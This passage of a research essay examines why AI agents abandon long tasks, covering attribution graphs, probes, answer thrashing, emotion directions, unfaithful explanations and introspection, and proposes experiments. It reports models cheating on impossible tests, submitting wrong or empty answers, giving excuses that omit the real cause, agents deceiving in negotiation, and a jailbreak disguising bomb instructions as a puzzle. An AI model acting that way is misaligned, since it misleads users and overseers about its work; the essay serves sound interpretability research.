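at the token where the paths to a command for file 61 and to a closing message separate. M is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so when M is 1.8, the stopping token is about six times as likely as the continuing one.

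Finding the right token takes some care because "I'll convert the next file" and "I'll stop here" begin with the same word and differ only after it. A closing message can also begin in many ways. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that a difference between two tokens is poorly defined when several continuations are acceptable, and describes an alternative that measures how far an intervention shifts the probabilities of all possible next tokens. For quitting, this measure would also count irrelevant changes, such as a switch from "convert" to "process". It is probably better to add up the probabilities of a fixed list of stopping tokens, do the same for continuing tokens, and take the logarithm of the ratio.

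### Estimating each feature's contribution

The usual estimate multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of M:

contribution of feature j ≈ z_j × ∂M/∂z_j

Here z_j is the activation of feature j, and ∂M/∂z_j is the gradient. A single backward pass gives all the gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses a version that compares two inputs and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections it scores.

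In an invented example, M is 1.8 after file 60 and three features are active. The researcher estimates each feature's contribution to M, then sets each feature to zero in turn and measures M again.

| Feature | Estimated contribution | M expected without it | M measured without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Long task" | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| "Hard task" | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Refusal | 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

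Removing the "hard task" feature lowers M by 2.0 and makes the continuing token more likely than the stopping token. Removing the "long task" feature lowers M by only 0.3, even though the estimates rank it as the most important. The estimates can be wrong in this way because a gradient describes only small changes. M might rise by 0.3 as the "long task" feature goes from 3 to 4 but stay flat below 3. M might also rise steeply as the "hard task" feature first becomes active, then level off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore recommends treating features with large scores as a shortlist to check by removing or replacing them.

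In the extreme case, the gradient is zero and the estimate misses the feature. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between two inputs. In the example, the average slope for the "hard task" feature between 0 and 2 is 1.0, which gives the correct contribution of 2.0. The paper's method blends the inputs instead of changing one feature directly, and ten steps take roughly ten times as long as one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy of the simple gradient estimate as an open problem, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes.

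The answer also depends on the baseline, which is zero for each feature in the table. If the "long task" feature is already at 3 in a 60-file job that the agent normally finishes, its extra contribution in the 200-file job is only (4 − 3) × 0.3 = 0.3.

### From a list of features to a graph

A list of contributions doesn't show how the features affect one another. A "hard task" feature might act on the stop directly, or it might activate a "long task" feature that does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace these steps, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

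1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation.
2. Run the model on one prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs. Keep the original attention patterns fixed, and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
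3. Compute the strength of each link as the source feature's activation times the weight of its connection to the target. The links into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the chosen output. The standard settings leave about a tenth of the features and links' endpoints while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that seem to do the same thing.
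6. Change these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes an imitation of the model. Without the error terms, the best imitation of an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt studied, but the imitation can still compute them differently.

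### A default "can't answer" pathway

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name and apologised that it could not find a record of him. Tracing back from the first token of the apology, they found a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switched these on, which suggests that the model declines by default.

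The model answered "Basketball" to the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, because features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the default "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain response.

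Other tests fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from that quarter.

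Later evidence suggests that not every model has such a default. The Qwen3-1.7B model that Kazei studied never declined an obscure question about events before its knowledge cutoff. If it had a default that only familiar names could override, it should have refused some of these questions. Researchers can look for the pathway in other open models with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public library for building attribution graphs and testing them by intervention. Its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

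If quitting works like this pathway, an agent could stop because something that normally keeps it working has weakened. A graph of the closing message might miss this, since it traces active features and the important feature would be inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppression only by building a second graph for Jordan. For the file job, the researcher would likewise need to build a graph from a run that continued after file 60 and trace back from the features that promote stopping.

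### A stop partway through a response

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which the model stopped partway through a response. They disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote one sentence of instructions, then wrote "However" and refused to continue. The model was refusing a harmful request rather than quitting a task, but the case shows how attribution can mislead about the cause of a stop.

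In the graph, "harmful request" features combined with "new sentence" features to promote the word "However". When the researchers suppressed the "new sentence" features while holding attention fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they let attention change as well, suppressing the same features made the model carry on with the instructions. The features influenced whether the model stopped through their effect on attention, which the graph treats as fixed, so the first test made them seem to affect only the wording.

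Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. This matters for quitting because an agent deciding what to do after file 60 has to draw on thousands of earlier tokens, and attention determines which ones it uses.

### Answer thrashing

In "answer thrashing", a model repeatedly tries to write one answer but writes another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from training in which the model kept correctly working out that the area of a triangle was 24, but wrote 48. It wrote that this was an accident, then joked that a demon had possessed it, and finally submitted 48. An error in the training data had rewarded the model for answering 48.

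Anthropic built an attribution graph for the "48" and traced it to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle applied to a token in the problem statement also produced the explanation that the standard answer was 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and the known training error supports this. The card does not report removing the feature to see whether the model would then write 24.

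Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model usually recovered from thrashing, but occasionally stopped trying to overcome the wrong answer and submitted an empty one, such as an empty list. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. It also affected text such as variable names in code, so Anthropic now attributes it to memorised sequences in general, not just wrongly labelled answers.

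A model that submits an empty list after working out the answer has come close to quitting. The published graph explains why Opus 4.6 wrote "48", but it doesn't explain why a model would submit an empty list. To explain that, a researcher would compare the scores for an empty list and for another attempt at the point where the model chooses between them. The memorised answer might matter only indirectly, by causing the repeated failures.

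Anthropic also looked for features related to emotion and found one for panic and anxiety in Opus 4.6. It was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. Based on the Mythos Preview figures, thrashing occurred in roughly 0.03% of Opus 4.6 transcripts, so the feature was usually active without any thrashing, let alone giving up.

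For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activations over 40 cases of thrashing. Activation along the directions for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. Activation along the directions for "calm" and "content" did the opposite. The card does not compare cases that ended in recovery with cases that ended in an empty answer, though that comparison would matter most for understanding quitting.

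The Opus 4.6 card also reports that the model sometimes avoided tasks that required a lot of manual counting or similar repetition. This avoidance resembles quitting more than thrashing does, but Anthropic reports no internal analysis of it.

### Desperation under task pressure

These directions come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition found leaving tasks incomplete. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. The resulting "desperate" direction responds to the concept of desperation, which does not show that the model feels anything.

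In one example from the study, the model was deep into a coding session with a shrinking token budget when it wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." The "desperate" direction rose at this point, and the "happy" direction fell. The Mythos Preview card describes two more cases, both involving repeated failure.

| Case | What the directions did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
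| Sonnet 4.5 notes how many tokens it has used | "Desperate" rises, "happy" falls | Writes that it will continue with the remaining tasks |
| Mythos Preview tries to prove an inequality that cannot be proved | "Desperate" rises with each failure, then drops when the model settles for a trivial case | Reworks the trivial case 56 times and submits an incorrect proof |
| Mythos Preview uses a command-line tool that returns nothing | "Frustrated" peaks early, "desperate" builds up, "sorry" rises near the end | Makes 847 attempts, then apologises that it cannot answer |

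In all three cases, the model kept working while the "desperate" direction was high. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests monitoring such directions for early warning of bad behaviour. An alarm for quitting based on the "desperate" direction would have gone off hundreds of attempts too early in the third case. The rise in "sorry" is also weak evidence of an approaching stop, because the model was already drafting its apology. Anthropic smoothed the activations over 500 tokens in the second case and 2,000 in the third, so the published curves cannot show whether a change came just before or just after a decision.

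Sofroniew and colleagues tested how desperation affects behaviour, but they measured cheating rather than abandoning a task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and added or subtracted the desperation direction at up to a tenth of the typical activation size. The model cheated in about 5% of runs at the strongest subtraction and about 70% at the strongest addition. With a "calm" direction, cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% as the direction's strength increased. Because adding and subtracting the same amount had opposite effects, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

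One of the tasks was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, the model cheated in 30% of runs. In one run where it didn't cheat, it wrote a correct solution, said that the time limit was probably too strict, and stopped. With moderate steering towards "desperate", it cheated every time, so more desperation led to fewer honest stops. But the tasks were impossible, and the same steering could have a different effect on an agent with 140 ordinary files left to convert.

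A small test without access to activations gives another reason not to assume that a tight token budget makes Sonnet 4.5 quit. The newsletter article *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes telling the model that it had about 500 tokens left when it had far more. All 50 runs met the article's criteria for a correct answer, the same success rate as without the message, though the plans the model wrote before coding were about 35% shorter relative to the code. The tasks were short, so the result may not apply to long agent runs. The article attributes failures in other runs to internal desperation, but many of them happened because hidden output limits cut the model off.

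### From one token to a whole run

A feature that a researcher labels "long task" might instead respond to large numbers or to lists of file names. The researcher can check this by giving the agent 200 tiny files and then five enormous ones. If the feature tracks the length of the work, it should be more active for the enormous files. *ADAG* (2026) saves time by using language models instead of people to describe a graph's components, but these descriptions need the same kind of check.

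Attribution is also hard to apply to a long run. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token, and the agent has used 48,000 tokens by file 60. That makes nearly five million active features, not counting the links between them. The published graphs are mostly of short prompts.

A graph also traces causes back only as far as the text the model has already written. Suppose the agent writes "this is taking a lot of space" after file 57 and begins its closing message after file 60. A graph of the closing message would probably lead back to that remark and treat it as an input, like the user's instructions. But the agent wrote the remark, so the researcher would have to build another graph to explain it, and perhaps more graphs to explain any earlier text that influenced it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*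 (2026) partly does this by tracing selected tokens in a model's reasoning and combining the results into a graph for each sentence, but it aims to detect reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation, not to explain a stop.

For a decision that builds up over several files, it would be better to measure q, the share of continuations that end in a quit. A feature's effect on q is hard to estimate with gradients, because q depends on thousands of randomly sampled tokens. But the researcher could use gradients to choose which features to test, taking the ten with the largest estimates. They could then remove each one separately while the agent converts files 51 to 53, and sample 30 continuations each time. With 30 more for comparison, the total would be 330 runs.

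Suppose q is 0.6 normally, 0.55 without the "long task" feature and 0.2 without the "hard task" feature. The drop of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.63, so it would probably not be due to chance, although testing ten features makes a false positive more likely. Removing equally active but unrelated features would show how much q changes after any disturbance of that size. If the "long task" feature had the largest effect on M after file 60, it would help determine how the agent begins its closing message. The "hard task" feature would still have more influence on whether the agent gets that far.

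## Does the stated reason match what predicted the stop?

A usage log can show that an agent had plenty of room left when it wrote that its context was nearly full, but it can't show why the agent stopped. To find out, a researcher could compare the reason the agent gives with one read from its activations. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) comes closest to this design. It studies whether a model speaks or stays silent in a group conversation, and compares the model's stated reason with a probe's reading.

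### Speaking, staying silent and giving a reason

The model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a synthetic conversation, then output one token to speak or another to stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of decision points. These opportunities to speak were of five types, such as correcting a fact, defining a concept or supplying data. The model could reason first or decide directly, and Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version for direct decisions.

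They trained linear probes to predict the decision and compared them with a text baseline that used the words of the conversation.

| Version | When the probe read the activations | Probe AUROC | Text baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | Before the reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first | After the reasoning | 0.976 | Not tested on the reasoning |
| Direct classifier | Before the decision | 0.997 | 0.621 |

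Before the reasoning, the probe outscored the baseline by 0.033, less than the margin of error on either score. Its score stayed at only 0.64 to 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then jumped at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model formed its decision while it reasoned. In a study of tool calls, probes scored above 0.9 before any reasoning, but the study's main results included no text baseline. The format also matters, since the activations contained a modest early signal when the model read complete conversations instead of three-line extracts.

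The two scores near 1 are less surprising. The probe read the direct classifier's activations just before it output its decision, and the other version may already have stated its decision by the end of its reasoning. The text baseline didn't include that reasoning, so we don't know whether the activations held any information beyond what was in it.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, the original model chose to speak almost every time, so disrupting the reasoning pushed it towards speaking whatever the text said. The difference of 12.6 points is therefore a fairer estimate of the content's effect. It measures how much more often decisions stayed the same when the model kept the first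 half of its real reasoning. This effect is modest but very unlikely to be chance. After further training, it ranged from −7.0 to +11.0 points across three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward.

A study of quitting would need the same control. If a researcher deletes an agent's remark about its context and the agent then behaves differently, the gap in the text could be the cause.

### Reading the explanation back from the text

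Mendi and Bent had GPT-5 sort the reason in each reasoning trace into one of the five types. For the original model, this type matched the one assigned to the conversation in 37.8% of cases. They then trained a probe on cases where the two types matched and applied it to the 82 to 89 cases for each version of the model where they differed.

| Version | When the probe read the activations | Matched the conversation's type | Matched the stated type |
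|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before the reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Original | After the reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | Before the reasoning | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | After the reasoning | 14.3% | 51.2% |
| Also rewarded for depending on its reasoning | Before the reasoning | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| Also rewarded for depending on its reasoning | After the reasoning | 19.5% | 39.0% |

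After the reasoning, the original model's activations matched the stated type twice as often as the conversation's type. Before the reasoning, they matched the stated type no more often than the conversation's type. The later result doesn't show that the model reported its real reason, because the model had already written the stated reason and the probe could have detected it from the text.

This is the study's most important warning for research on quitting, because a probe applied after an agent writes "my context is nearly full" will probably detect "length" in the activations even if something else caused the stop.

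Mendi and Bent report that the match largely disappears in all three versions when measured before the reasoning, but their figures show no drop for the version rewarded for accuracy. Its activations matched the stated type in 51.2% of cases at both points. Neither result was statistically significant, so this version could have represented its reason early, or the match could be chance.

A more basic limitation is that the conversation's type indicates why the model should have spoken, which may not be why it did. The study can therefore show that an explanation formed late, but not that it was wrong.

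The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labelled 120 of the reasoning traces. Their agreement with GPT-5, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.42 and 0.53, but their agreement with each other was only 0.21. "Length", "difficulty" and "refusal" may be easier to tell apart, but a researcher would have to check.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

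Models have repeatedly given explanations that omit what drove their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention the cues. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

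*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low rates are not universal. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. An agent's chain of thought could likewise contain a reason for quitting that its closing message leaves out, so a researcher should classify the two separately.

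These percentages are approximate. A keyword can appear when the model mentions the hint without acknowledging the hint's influence, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

Activations can sometimes reveal an influence that the text omits. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, and "aligned" if it would have given that answer anyway. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint, then trained probes to identify the motivated ones. Probes that used activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano did when it read the complete reasoning, and probes that used activations from after the reasoning did better.

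This is the closest existing precedent for a reason probe, because the experimenters knew what had changed the answer. But GPT-5 nano is a small model and may be a weak text baseline. The probe may also have detected wrong answers rather than the hint's influence. If a model usually answers correctly on its own, most hints that change its answer will point to a wrong one.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify which answer the hint had suggested. For two of the models, it was right more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning, even when the model had not followed the hint. Similarly, a probe could detect that an agent's context was nearly full even if that was not why the agent stopped.

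Researchers can also search for causes they didn't suspect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method that changes one property of the input at a time and checks whether the decision changes. Across seven models, it found influences that did not appear in the reasoning, including gender and race in hiring decisions and the formality of an applicant's writing. For the file job, the same method could vary the file names or the wording of the request.

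Sometimes the reasoning does contain a reason, but it has little to do with the instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so. Claude's reasoning might seem responsible to a reader who didn't know that the user had asked it to follow the source. An agent that cites caution when it quits could mislead readers in the same way.

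### Reports that depend on internal states

Other experiments show that models can sometimes report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, added a vector for a concept such as "bread", and asked whether they detected anything and what it was. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

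Researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, mainly in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

| Study | Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% |
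| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B with its refusal direction erased | 63.8% | 24.1% |

Noticing that something is unusual seems to be easier than identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. If quitting works similarly, an agent might detect that a run is going badly and then give a common excuse for it. In classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people similarly gave confident reasons for choices that demonstrably had other causes.

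Erasing the refusal direction could change both whether an agent quits and how readily it reports on itself, so a change in its explanation would be hard to interpret in the tests proposed earlier.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model to explain an action. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had also injected that concept into its activations before the word appeared. So its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. When it accepted the word, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Likewise, a model could correctly report that it meant to stop but give the wrong reason.

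Some of these successes may require less self-knowledge than they appear to. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with a topic but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in this condition too, and could not reliably tell it apart from a real injection even when offered both as answers. The models may have detected that something was odd without distinguishing a strange prompt from a change to their activations.

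In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a model's own report. They altered the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Information can therefore be present in the activations long before the model can report it. The model's later success is less impressive than it looks, because a simple probe could find the altered sentence at above-chance rates even in an untrained network.

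The evidence most relevant to quitting comes from research on the reasons behind choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute.

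| Training step | Correlation between choices and hidden weights | Correlation between stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to act on the weights well before it could report them, and its reports improved without training on reporting. But even an accurate report might not come from the process that made the choice. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues used attribution to score how much each trained component contributed to the choice and to the report. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. The groups overlapped too much to judge a single model by this measure. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right reason through a process unrelated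 to the one that made the choice.

So self-reports can depend on internal states, but the evidence comes mainly from injected concepts and trained preferences. An agent that quits isn't told what to look for. When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

### A matching test for quitting

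A full test needs stops whose causes the experimenter has set. In this proposed version for the 200-file job, all the numbers are invented.

| Cause | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|
| Length | Fills the context with earlier work, so the remaining files really do not fit |
| Difficulty | Replaces the remaining files with ones in a badly damaged format |
| Refusal | Puts material that the model refuses to process in the remaining files |

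A stop at a real limit is not a quit, but it gives the probe an example of stopping because of length. Some stops in each condition will still have other causes. If the agent stops in 10% of normal runs and 80% of runs with a full context, and the full context only adds stops, then the share it caused is

(0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 87.5%

The training data should include runs where a possible cause of stopping, such as a full context, was present but the agent carried on. Otherwise the "length" probe could learn to detect whether the context is full instead of whether a full context caused the stop. In the same way, a probe could detect a hint that the model had ignored.

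The researcher would then apply the probes to ordinary quits, at a fixed distance well before the first hint of a reason. They should also test the probes on quits with known causes in a different kind of job, because the decision probes that Mendi and Bent trained on short extracts performed near chance on complete conversations.

People who can't see the probe's results would classify the stated reasons. The agent should give its reason unprompted or after it has stopped, because requiring an explanation first could change the decision, as it did for bailing.

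Suppose the study collects 100 quits:

| Stated reason | Probe reads length | Probe reads difficulty | Probe reads refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 | 42 | 4 | 70 |
| Difficulty | 3 | 16 | 1 | 20 |
| Refusal | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

The stated reason and the probe agree on 24 + 16 + 5 = 45 quits. Some agreement would occur by chance, because both use some categories often. The expected amount is

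chance = (0.70 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0.60) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.34

κ = (0.45 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.17

With 100 quits, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.02 to 0.31, so the match is barely better than chance. The agent gave length as its reason for 70 quits, but the probe indicated length for only 30, so they had to disagree on at least 40. Because of this, kappa could not have exceeded 0.39.

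A low kappa doesn't show whether the agent's stated reasons or the probe's predictions are wrong. If every stated reason were correct, the probe would be right about only 45 of the 100 quits. If the probe had been right 85% of the time on held-out stops with known causes, its usual error rate probably wouldn't explain 55 disagreements. But natural quits might look different inside the model from the ones the researcher set up, and the probe might then fail on them.

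The researcher should also have another language model predict the stated reason from the log up to the same point. If that model predicts it as accurately as the probe does, the stated reason may be a plausible excuse drawn from the visible text.

### Changing one cause at a time

The 42 quits in which the agent blamed length and the probe read difficulty are the most informative. To see which was right, the researcher would save those runs after file 50 and continue each one several times under different conditions. Suppose this gives:

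| What the researcher changes after file 50 | Runs that quit | Quits that blame length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 70% |
| Adds an accurate count of the tokens left | 58% | 10% |
| Makes the remaining files easier | 15% | 70% |

The token count changes the reason the agent gives but hardly changes how often it quits. Easier files prevent most of the quits, but the agent still blames length when it does quit. These results would be strong evidence that difficulty caused many of the quits and that the stated reason was wrong. If the token count had instead cut the quit rate to 15%, the more likely cause would have been that the agent misjudged how much room it had left. Cognition's switch to a larger context window was an informal version of this test, but it covered only whether the agent stopped, not the reason it gave.

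Each possible outcome predicts a different combination of results:

| Outcome | Probe reading before the explanation | Effect of removing a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | The stated reason | Removing the stated cause prevents many quits |
| Wrong report | A different reason | Removing the stated cause does little, and removing the other one prevents many quits |
| Several causes, one named | More than one reason | Removing either cause prevents some quits |
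| No reason represented before the text | No reason above chance | Changing the task may still affect quitting, but the probe reads a reason only once the agent writes it |

A stop may have several causes, so the researcher needs a separate yes-or-no probe for each reason. A single probe that picks one of three reasons would miss any others that also applied. The last outcome is the hardest to establish because a failed probe is only weak evidence that a reason is absent.

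Changing the task also changes the text, so the agent could adjust its explanation just by reading the new token count. Steering doesn't change the earlier text, but models often write reasoning that justifies a steered choice. The researcher would therefore have to compare steering directions that cause equally many stops. If the agent complained about length when steered along a length direction and about difficulty when steered along a difficulty direction, its explanations would depend on what caused the stop. If it wrote "my context is nearly full" in both cases, it would be giving a standard excuse regardless of the cause.

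### False explanations and deception

A model can give a false explanation without lying. It may have misjudged its context, or it may have had no readable reason before it wrote one. Calling the explanation deceptive requires further evidence that the model represented a different reason and gave the false one to mislead the user.

*Trilemma* (2026) shows what such evidence can look like. Its agents discussed how to assign staff to tasks, and honestly explaining their position would have revealed confidential information. Of 140 agents running on open models, 41 made a specific false claim and 66 others misled without making one. Only 8 of the 41 false claims were complete inventions, and most of the deception relied on true facts. A misleading excuse for quitting could likewise be true in every detail. For example, an agent could give an accurate token count as its reason when it quit because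 the task was difficult.

The boundary can still be unclear when the reasoning is visible. In 20 cases, an agent acknowledged that its claim was false or doubtful. In 18 of them it argued the doubt away, and in 12 of those it ended up treating the claim as true.

In the file job, a researcher could vary whether the agent expects the user to check the usage log, and give the agent the same token count in every run. If the agent quit equally often but blamed its context much less when it expected a check, that would suggest it was adapting its excuse to what the user could discover. An honest mistake about the context should appear about equally often in both conditions.
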